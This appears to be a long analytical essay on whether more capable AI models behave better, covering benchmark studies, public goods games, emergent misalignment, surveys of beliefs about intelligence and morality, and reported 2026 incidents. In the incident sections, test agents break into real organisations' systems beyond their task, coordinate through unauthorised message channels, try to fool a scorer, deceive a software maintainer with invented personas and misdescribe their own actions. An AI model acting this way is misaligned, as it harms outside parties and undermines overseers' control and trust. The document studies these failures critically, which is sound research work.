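| Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

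More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but more likely to flatter the user. They also had more knowledge of dangerous subjects, which is unsurprising because they had more knowledge of every kind. The result for adventure games is weaker than it looks, because the models' scores on them differed very little.

Ren and colleagues also analysed 27 base models, which developers hadn't yet trained for chat. Of these studies, this analysis comes closest to separating capability from later training. The correlation between capability and avoiding misconceptions was 0.70 in base models and 0.81 in chat models. For flattery, it was −0.66 in base models and −0.67 in chat models. Ren and colleagues report that their results generally changed little when they used base models.

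So safety training probably isn't the only reason that more capable models do better on tests of moral knowledge. A model that is better at predicting human writing can learn more about people's moral views. Later training may strengthen this connection, as it seems to have done for misconceptions. But in these models it did almost nothing to weaken the connection between capability and flattery.

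All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their methods since. But *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, found a similar split: larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A statement is honest if the speaker believes it, whether or not it is accurate, so a car dealer who believes a faulty car is safe and says so is honest but inaccurate. Most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness, yet many lied when the researchers pressured them. Fairly simple changes to the models made them more honest, which suggests that developers can improve honesty if they work on it directly.

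### Reasoning and generosity

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how models behave when being generous means giving something up, which answering a question about a car crash doesn't require. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, and each either keeps the points or puts them all into a shared pot. The pot is then doubled and split equally among all four players, including any who contributed nothing.

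| Other players who contribute | Player's points after contributing | Player's points after keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player gets back only half of what she contributes, so she is always 50 points better off if she keeps her points. But if all four players contribute, each gets 200, twice as much as if nobody does.

Li and Shirado had each model play a single round 100 times, and compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same company:

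| Company | Ordinary model | How often it contributed | Reasoning model | How often it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | the same, with extended thinking | 93% |

The OpenAI and Google results are striking, but Claude contributed nearly as often with reasoning as without it, so reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model selfish. DeepSeek's ordinary model was quite selfish even without reasoning at length.

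Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason at greater length. It contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly but only 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. This is a better test of reasoning than comparing two models, because everything else about the model stayed the same. Its weakness is that GPT-4o chose the steps, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", which would lead it to keep the points.

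The instructions also didn't specify whether the aim was to earn points or to be kind. A model that keeps imaginary points may be treating the exercise as a game to win, and someone who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. So the experiment is only weak evidence about how a reasoning model would treat a person who needed help.

In another experiment, groups of four models played the game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but GPT-4o gradually contributed less. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

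The Warwick students with high test scores learned to cooperate because it earned them more, but the o1 groups didn't learn this, so they failed even at earning points. Li and Shirado hadn't told the models how many rounds there would be, which made it harder to plan ahead. But the result seems to show short-sightedness as much as greed, and a more far-sighted model might have cooperated without being any kinder.

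Li and Shirado suggest that developers taught these models to be generous by rewarding answers that people liked. They think the selfishness may come from reasoning techniques that grew out of research on games such as poker, where one player can win only if another loses. The first suggestion is plausible, but the second is more speculative. A simpler possible explanation is that careful reasoning makes a model more likely to find the textbook answer to a one-off game of this kind, which is to keep the points.

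These models are old by now, but it is still interesting that reasoning brought models closer to people's judgements in Takemoto's study and made several less generous in this one. A model can get better at choosing what people would choose in a dilemma where it has nothing to lose, while becoming less willing to give up points.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

More recent tests give models tools and let them act. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved in simulated security tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the limits of its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks didn't affect any real systems, and AISI had switched off the safeguards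 that normally block this kind of activity.

Astra is also a much more capable model than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a different test, in which AISI asked models to break into a well-defended simulated network. Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol always failed.

The more capable model broke the rules more often, but an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted a forbidden attack in 40% of runs. If Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, their results would almost exactly match the published figures, even though both were equally willing. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged more often in other forbidden activities, such as using fake identities to deceive developers.

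Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring skill and conduct separately. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for much simpler agents in 98 small simulated worlds. In one of them, an agent on its way to a goal can let a trolley kill five people, divert it so that it kills three, or push one person in front of it. One score measures whether the agent reaches its goal, and another measures how well its behaviour fits a ranked list of moral rules, which somebody still has to choose. Diverting the trolley scores highest on conduct if avoiding personal violence ranks above saving lives, and pushing the person scores highest if the order is reversed.

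Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its limits and then took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This looks like moral competence without moral motivation, though people also make such excuses when they half believe them.

Astra may also have realised that it was in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. If so, Astra may have been playing a role rather than misbehaving. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

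OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion about the same two models. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also gave the models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

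OpenAI's results and AISI's could all be correct, although OpenAI has an interest in reporting good results about its own product and acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI built the second test from what it had learned about an earlier failure, and a developer can train a known fault out of a model without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The two models differ in training as well as capability, so neither set of results can show the effect of capability alone.

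Tests of other models have had similarly mixed results. When AISI tested models for cheating, which means reaching a goal in a way that nobody intended or authorised, every model attempted it. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. Current models seem to cut corners to finish a task much more often than they work against the people who set it.

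### Changing a model's values

If a model can be skilled without being good, it should be possible to make its values worse without making it less capable. Researchers have found a surprisingly easy way to make them worse. When they train a model to write bad code or give bad advice on one subject, it often starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which they call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to give harmful advice about cars might also start to recommend dangerous medicines.

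*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect is also easy to reverse. A model that had learned to write insecure code stopped misbehaving after further training on a small number of correct answers, even when those answers were about a different subject.

These results could mean that the model's abilities survive while its values change. A few good answers couldn't have taught the model the difference between right and wrong from scratch. It presumably could already tell the difference, and the training changed how it used that ability. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis would expect this. The evidence is imperfect, because when the researchers briefly trained GPT-4o on harmless human-written answers, it became slightly incoherent as well as mildly misaligned. They would need to test the model's abilities before and after each change to be confident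 that those abilities survive.

But the results also suggest that a model's values are connected. When the researchers trained the model to do one bad thing, it also did many others they hadn't trained it to do. If the model stored each of its goals separately, changing one would have left the rest unchanged.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to teach a model one narrow bad habit while keeping it well behaved in general. They varied the training schedule but found no strong example of a model that learned the habit equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The misbehaviour varied across questions, and the model's internal activity before the training partly predicted which questions it would affect most. So the effect of training depends partly on connections that the model has already formed. Testing several schedules for one habit doesn't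 rule out that other methods could separate those connections.

Both readings are probably right. A model's values seem to shift in clusters, which is a problem for the claim that every combination of goals is equally easy to build. But these experiments link one kind of bad behaviour to another, not to low ability. A model whose values all get worse together could be more dangerous than one with a single bad habit and otherwise good values.

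The same connections can help developers, because good training in one area also improved behaviour in others. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* warns that this kind of misalignment may be unusually easy to fix, and that light retraining won't necessarily work on other kinds.

### Testing models for wisdom

Igor Grossmann has also worked on what wisdom would be in a machine. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, he, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) argue that metacognition is central to building wise AI.

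One part of metacognition that is fairly easy to measure is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% confident in each of its answers and gets 90% of them right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a common measure called the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the first model appears better calibrated, although its advantage comes entirely from getting more answers right.

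*Safetywashing* compared the Brier score with a measure that gives both of these models a perfect score. Among chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, while the second measure's was only 0.20. More accurate models were therefore only slightly better at matching their confidence to their accuracy. Chat models were also worse at this than base models, with errors 11.5% larger on average. The reason may be that training a model to give answers people like makes it express too much confidence, but the study didn't test this.

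Good estimates of confidence are at most a small part of wisdom, as Watson's success at *Jeopardy!* showed. Whether a model examines its own conduct is harder to measure. AISI found that models which had cheated didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often hadn't mentioned the cheating in their reasoning. A person who did this might be lying or might never have thought about what she was doing, and AISI's finding fits either explanation.

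A test that gave credit for consulting others would have rated Astra as the wisest of the three models in the security tests, although it also completed the most forbidden attacks. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

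## The recorded conduct of capable AI agents in 2026

In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra's attacks couldn't hurt anyone. But between April and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked people and companies outside the tests, over the real internet.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,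 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a shared store of software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

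Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags, so they didn't need Hugging Face to find them. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check whether they had used the right flaw. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

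OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so the agents would have passed by handing in the flags they had calculated, and the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Their mistake was understandable, since the published test does make the check. Even so, hundreds of agents used previously unknown security flaws to break into a company's servers for the sake of a test result. This took a great deal of instrumental intelligence, but it is hard to see any wisdom in it.

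The figures on motives are rough because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some of the attackers were themselves Sol agents, though about 95% were copies of an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues warn that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and may have described the agents too charitably.

### What the attackers knew about right and wrong

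The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to do unauthorised harm to real systems. After a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent carried on as if somebody with authority had given permission.

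Some agents refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical." Another limited its actions and avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. One agent suggested sending the owner of a private data set one polite email to ask for access, and asked whether the others objected. Another agent vetoed the email on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the stolen passwords and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

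These agents had a fair amount of moral competence. They could tell that they were attacking an outsider and that this was wrong, but knowing this usually had little effect on what they did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

The agents were much more considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ruined their own chances of passing by running a risky experiment for the others. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents described this as altruism. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training its models to work with other agents on some tasks. This loyalty made the attack possible. Helping one's own side isn't good evidence of goodness, since a gang of burglars may also be generous with one another.

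### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the tests.

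Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and never stopped for that reason |
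| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the company was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. People also tend to accept a weak argument when it lets them do what they were going to do anyway. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, even though it had to open an email account and try to buy a phone number to carry out its plan.

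Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for the research model, though even that model went further than Anthropic would have liked. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that kept going after recognising a real system assumed the system was part of the exercise, but its description of the four Opus 4.7 runs mentions this assumption for only two.

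The newest model behaved best. This would be encouraging if it were part of a trend, but Anthropic points out that three unrelated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, according to its *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

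In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the code with a different version and claimed to have corrected an accident, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real harm.

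The agent deceived people without being told to. AISI concludes that it did so because deception seemed to be a way to complete its task. To deceive them, it had to predict what would make a stranger suspicious and what excuse he might accept, so understanding people made it more dangerous.

It isn't clear that the agent knew it was deceiving real people. It reasoned that the software site was probably "genuinely real", but iTnews reports that it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI had also misconfigured some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't succeed without exceeding the limits of its task. The misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

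### GPT-6.1 Astra and the developers' own assessments

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

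Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to leave a job half finished. The two changes may be connected. A model that keeps looking for a way round every obstacle will finish more jobs, but some of those obstacles will be limits that somebody set on purpose. Jain said it remains difficult to make a model persistent without making it exceed its permissions.

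OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits, although AISI's simulations suggested the opposite. If OpenAI's tests are right, its models' conduct improved with one step up in capability and worsened with the next. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same underlying model and use further training to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI evidently expects to improve the model's conduct without giving up its abilities, though it hasn't yet shown that it can.

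OpenAI and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the summer's events. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on.

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Opus 5.5. A rating can rise because a model is more skilful, even if it is no more willing to do harm, or because the developer has become less sure of its evidence. The higher rating therefore doesn't by itself mean that Opus 5.5 has worse values.

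### How often agents behave like this

The share of runs that went wrong varies enormously from one set of tests to another:

| Tests | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action against real targets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI, five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's figure is probably so low because most of its agents never came across a real target, so they had no chance to attack one or refuse to. AISI's figure for Mythos 5 may overstate how often the model would start such an attack by itself, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

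The Hugging Face figures have a similar problem. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were a small minority. If there were 20,000 agents, only 3.5% took part. But most of the others never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main period of the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. That is a better measure of how agents responded to temptation, although agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find the board.

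These figures all come from hacking tests, not from the ordinary work that people give to agents. The test instructions encouraged the agents to attack something, which explains why they were hacking but not why they attacked targets they hadn't been assigned.

The developers had also switched off some of their usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that running its agents with the instructions and software its customers get could reduce their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An agent's conduct evidently depends heavily on its circumstances as well as its values.

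Some incidents probably never come to light. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic began looking for breaches only after OpenAI's announcement, about three months after the earliest one. Engadget lists several more cases that OpenAI has since acknowledged, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 occasions when agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites.

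### Whether single-mindedness is an excuse

The agents don't seem to have been malicious. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks too single-mindedly.

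That description doesn't quite fit the Hugging Face attackers. They had instructions to use one specified flaw, so an agent devoted to its assigned task would have tried the flaw and reported that it didn't work. Instead, they tried to pass by any means, and some gave up on passing to help the others.

Single-mindedness is also compatible with a lack of moral motivation. A lorry driver who sees a child in the road and doesn't brake because he is late cares too little about her, though he has no wish to hurt her. An agent that recognises that a computer belongs to an outsider and breaks into it to pass a test is in much the same position. The refusals and the vetoed email suggest that these agents had some moral motivation, but it was usually too weak to outweigh the wish to pass.

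Mistakenly believing that an action is harmless is a better excuse. An actor who stabs a colleague with what he thinks is a stage knife may be a kind man, and we can judge him by what he does when he sees real blood. When there was evidence that their actions had real effects, Anthropic's research model stopped, Mythos 5 concluded that the evidence was fake, and Opus 4.7 carried on.

The agent's motive makes little difference to a company that has already lost its data, but it matters more to whoever might be attacked next. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it learned that the company's network was unconnected to its test, whereas an agent that wanted to do harm would have had reason to stay. But an agent indifferent to harm would presumably have wiped the servers if that had helped it pass.

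An agent's motive also affects which remedies will work. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping when a task is impossible. This could work well on an agent whose only aim is to finish its task, but a hostile agent could learn to stop during training and wait for a better opportunity. Its good behaviour in tests would then make it harder to catch.

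## Surveys of what people and philosophers believe about intelligence and goodness

Few people who rely on an AI agent will read a record of its conduct, so they have to guess what it is like from the little they know, which is often just that it is intelligent. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to find out whether people who hear that a machine is intelligent also conclude that it is good.

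### Tom and OmegaAI

In the five main studies, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In some studies, one group read that experts had rated OmegaAI extremely high in intelligence, and another group read that experts had rated it very low. Both groups then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be, from 1 to 7.

In other studies, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, read that a breakthrough had made it superintelligent, and rated it again. OmegaAI's breakthrough was in machine learning, and Tom's was a pill. This is the better test, because people comparing two separate AIs may assume that the more intelligent one comes from a more careful company. Here the company stays the same, and the only change described is a gain in intelligence.

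In both designs, people rated OmegaAI as more moral when it was more intelligent. They rated a highly intelligent OmegaAI at 3.49 for morality and an unintelligent one at 2.55. When they watched it become superintelligent, its rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54. Tom's morality rating also rose with his intelligence, but only from 3.99 to 4.22.

However, these studies compare extremes. In two of the four pilot studies, OmegaAI started roughly as capable as ChatGPT. Becoming superintelligent raised its morality rating only from 3.22 to 3.46 in one study and from 2.68 to 3.12 in the other. People probably don't conclude that a slightly better model is much kinder. In all six studies that asked about morality as a whole, people rated even the most intelligent AI as less moral than the average person.

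People also inferred intelligence from morality. In one study, they raised their ratings of OmegaAI's intelligence from 4.26 to 5.25 when it became more moral. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which someone who learns one good thing about a stranger tends to assume other good things. Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo can't explain their results, because the effects differed in size between traits and between Tom and OmegaAI. That is a good argument against a uniform halo, but participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except that it was clever, so they may have used that fact to answer every question.

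### When intelligence only means reaching one's goals

People may have inferred morality because the everyday word "intelligent" suggests good sense. In the last three studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it had. By that definition, an efficient torturer is intelligent. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing what is right) and moral motivation (caring about it).

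People still inferred both. In Study 2a, which compared separate groups, the effect of intelligence (partial eta squared) was 0.50 for competence and 0.16 for motivation. This statistic compares the variation in ratings that goes with the agent's intelligence with the unexplained variation. The two were equal for competence, while for motivation the first was about a fifth as large as the second, which is still a substantial effect for a trait that the definition left out.

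Study 2b asked people before and after the breakthrough. Myers and Everett report these average ratings in their supplement:

| | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Ratings of moral motivation rose by an average of 1.75 points for OmegaAI and 0.84 for Tom. Dividing each average by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much the changes varied between participants, gives an effect size (*d*) of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of participants would have raised OmegaAI's rating and about 71% would have raised Tom's.

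OmegaAI gained more, but it started lower and still finished below Tom. People may not see motives in a machine that fails at everything, but they presumably assume that even a very unintelligent man loves his family. Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people see morality as natural in humans but as something an AI would have to work out. OmegaAI's larger gain therefore seems to reflect a machine catching up with people more than a belief that intelligence makes machines especially kind.

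In Study 3, participants rated how much the breakthrough would change each trait, using a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". They expected moral motivation to increase about as much for Tom (*d* = 0.89) as for OmegaAI (*d* = 0.92). So people endorse the inference when asked directly, although asking how much a trait would change encourages them to move the slider.

### More trust, but not less fear

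More intelligence made people trust the AI more in eight of the nine studies. In the other, one of the pilots that began with an AI like ChatGPT, trust fell slightly.

The results for danger were much less consistent. Greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in four studies and slightly less dangerous in two, and made no clear difference in three. Myers and Everett think two effects partly cancel out. A cleverer machine can do more harm, but people also expect it to care more about avoiding harm.

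The AI's initial level of intelligence may also matter. In the four main studies that asked for ratings, people rated the danger of a very unintelligent AI between 4.4 and 4.7. In the two pilots that started with an ordinary AI, they rated that AI's danger at only about 4. A very unintelligent AI may seem dangerous because it makes mistakes, so more intelligence would remove one danger while adding another. This would explain why fear rose clearly in those two pilots but hardly moved in most of the main studies.

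Myers and Everett write in their discussion that greater intelligence reduced fear of humans, but their tables show that fear of Tom, the human character, did not change significantly in one study and rose in three others. People seem to find a man somewhat more threatening when he is more intelligent.

In Study 3, people expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These beliefs are compatible, just as a passenger may trust an airline pilot far more than a cyclist while knowing that the pilot could kill many more people. Participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. But among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected more moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness, perhaps because they were thinking of someone who can justify anything.

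The public doesn't simply believe that smarter machines are safe. Developers and regulators should worry more that people base some of their trust in these machines on a motive they have inferred from the machines' skill. Myers and Everett warn that if people credit intelligence for what safety work has achieved, they may see less need to fund that work.

### How far these results reach

All the participants were from the United Kingdom and took part online. Nearly all the questions were about hypothetical agents, and participants had to accept that the experts' assessments were entirely correct. In real life, people hear about a machine's intelligence from the company that sells it, and they can watch how it behaves. If an AI assistant deletes their files, they may stop inferring from its exam results that it is kind.

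Other research suggests that the source of the intelligence matters. Myers and Everett cite work by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated immorality with superhuman thinking ability gained through brain technology. Myers and Everett suggest that such enhancement seems unnatural in a person but not in a machine. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tom got his superhuman intelligence from a pill and people still rated him slightly more moral than before.

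People also distinguish between kinds of AI. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), participants rated 14 AIs and 12 other entities on qualities of mind and morality. They gave the AIs low to moderate scores for mental agency, and these went together with higher scores for moral agency. A moral agent is responsible for what he does but isn't necessarily good, which is why people can blame a burglar. The study therefore supports a link between seeming to have a mind and seeming responsible, but it provides little evidence about whether people expect a clever machine to behave well.

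### Who seems wise in different countries

A machine might also win people's trust by seeming wise. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) examines how about 2,700 people, in places including Morocco, Slovakia, Peru and rural India, decide who is wise.

Each participant compared one person with nine others. The ten included a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old and the participant. For each pair, the participant imagined both people facing a hard choice with no clear right answer, and judged which was more likely to do each of 19 things, such as "think logically" or "care for others' feelings". Later the participant rated how wise each person was.

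The answers fell into two groups. Rudnev and colleagues call the first reflective orientation. It covers thinking logically, but also thinking before acting, looking at an issue in many ways, using past experience and controlling one's emotions. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers caring about others' feelings, considering their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. Both groups appeared in all eight cultural regions the researchers compared.

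Reflective orientation had a correlation of 0.47 with ratings of wisdom, while socio-emotional awareness had a correlation of only 0.23. This doesn't show that ordinary people equate wisdom with logic, because logic is only one part of reflective orientation, which also includes controlling one's emotions. Reflective orientation also accounts for only 22% of the variation in wisdom ratings.

Surprisingly, among people who seemed equally unreflective, those who seemed more socio-emotionally aware got lower wisdom ratings. Participants may have been picturing someone who gives money to everyone who asks. Among highly reflective people, the same quality slightly raised the ratings, and only people who seemed high on both got the highest ratings. So most participants seem to think that a wise person must first be reflective, and that concern for others then adds to wisdom.

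If people apply the same standard to machines, a calm, logical and well-informed chatbot could seem fairly wise without seeming to care about anyone. But Rudnev and colleagues didn't ask about machines, and their participants may have been judging social roles as much as minds. Prestige could partly explain why participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, even though they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more aware of feelings.

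The samples also limit the findings, because the participants weren't representative of their countries, and those in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were university students. Still, the researchers had expected large cultural differences, partly because philosophical traditions describe wisdom so differently, but they found few. It is risky to infer what people in a country believe from what its classic philosophers wrote.

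### What philosophers believe about morality

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, report the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Two of the questions, on moral realism and moral internalism, bear on the argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them.

Dung reports that 65.35% of the survey's metaethicists, who specialise in questions about the nature of morality, accept or lean towards moral realism. On moral motivation, 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. Philosophers in general are just as divided. According to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41.01% of the 1,429 who answered favour internalism and 39.33% favour externalism.

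The argument needs both realism and internalism, and these percentages don't show how many metaethicists hold both. Suppose 100 metaethicists answered both questions, and 65 are realists and 41 are internalists. The number who hold both views could be as high as 41, if every internalist is a realist, or as low as 6, if all 35 non-realists are internalists. With the exact percentages, the overlap could be from about 6.5% to 41.2%.

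If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.6535 × 0.4118, or about 27%. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower. This makes sense, because someone who thinks moral facts hold regardless of how anyone feels about them may find it easy to believe that a person could know such a fact and not care.

Even an exact figure for the overlap wouldn't show how many philosophers think that a superintelligence would be good. For example, one informal estimate used individual answers to the 2009 version of the survey to count the people who held both views. It treated everyone else who had given a clear answer as accepting the orthogonality thesis, and so put acceptance among philosophers at 66%.

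That conclusion doesn't follow. A philosopher can reject moral realism and still think, as some followers of Kant do, that any fully rational agent would respect others. The estimate counts her as accepting orthogonality, though she may well deny it. Another philosopher might accept both realism and internalism but think internalism is true only of psychologically normal human beings. He could then think a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but the estimate counts him as denying this.

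These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which is larger. Suppose the estimate puts 66 of 100 philosophers on the "accept" side and 34 on the other. If it is wrong about 20 of the 66 and 4 of the 34, the true figure is 50%. If it is wrong about 4 of the 66 and 18 of the 34, the true figure is 80%. When readers raised objections of this kind, the estimate's author agreed and said the correct figure might be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

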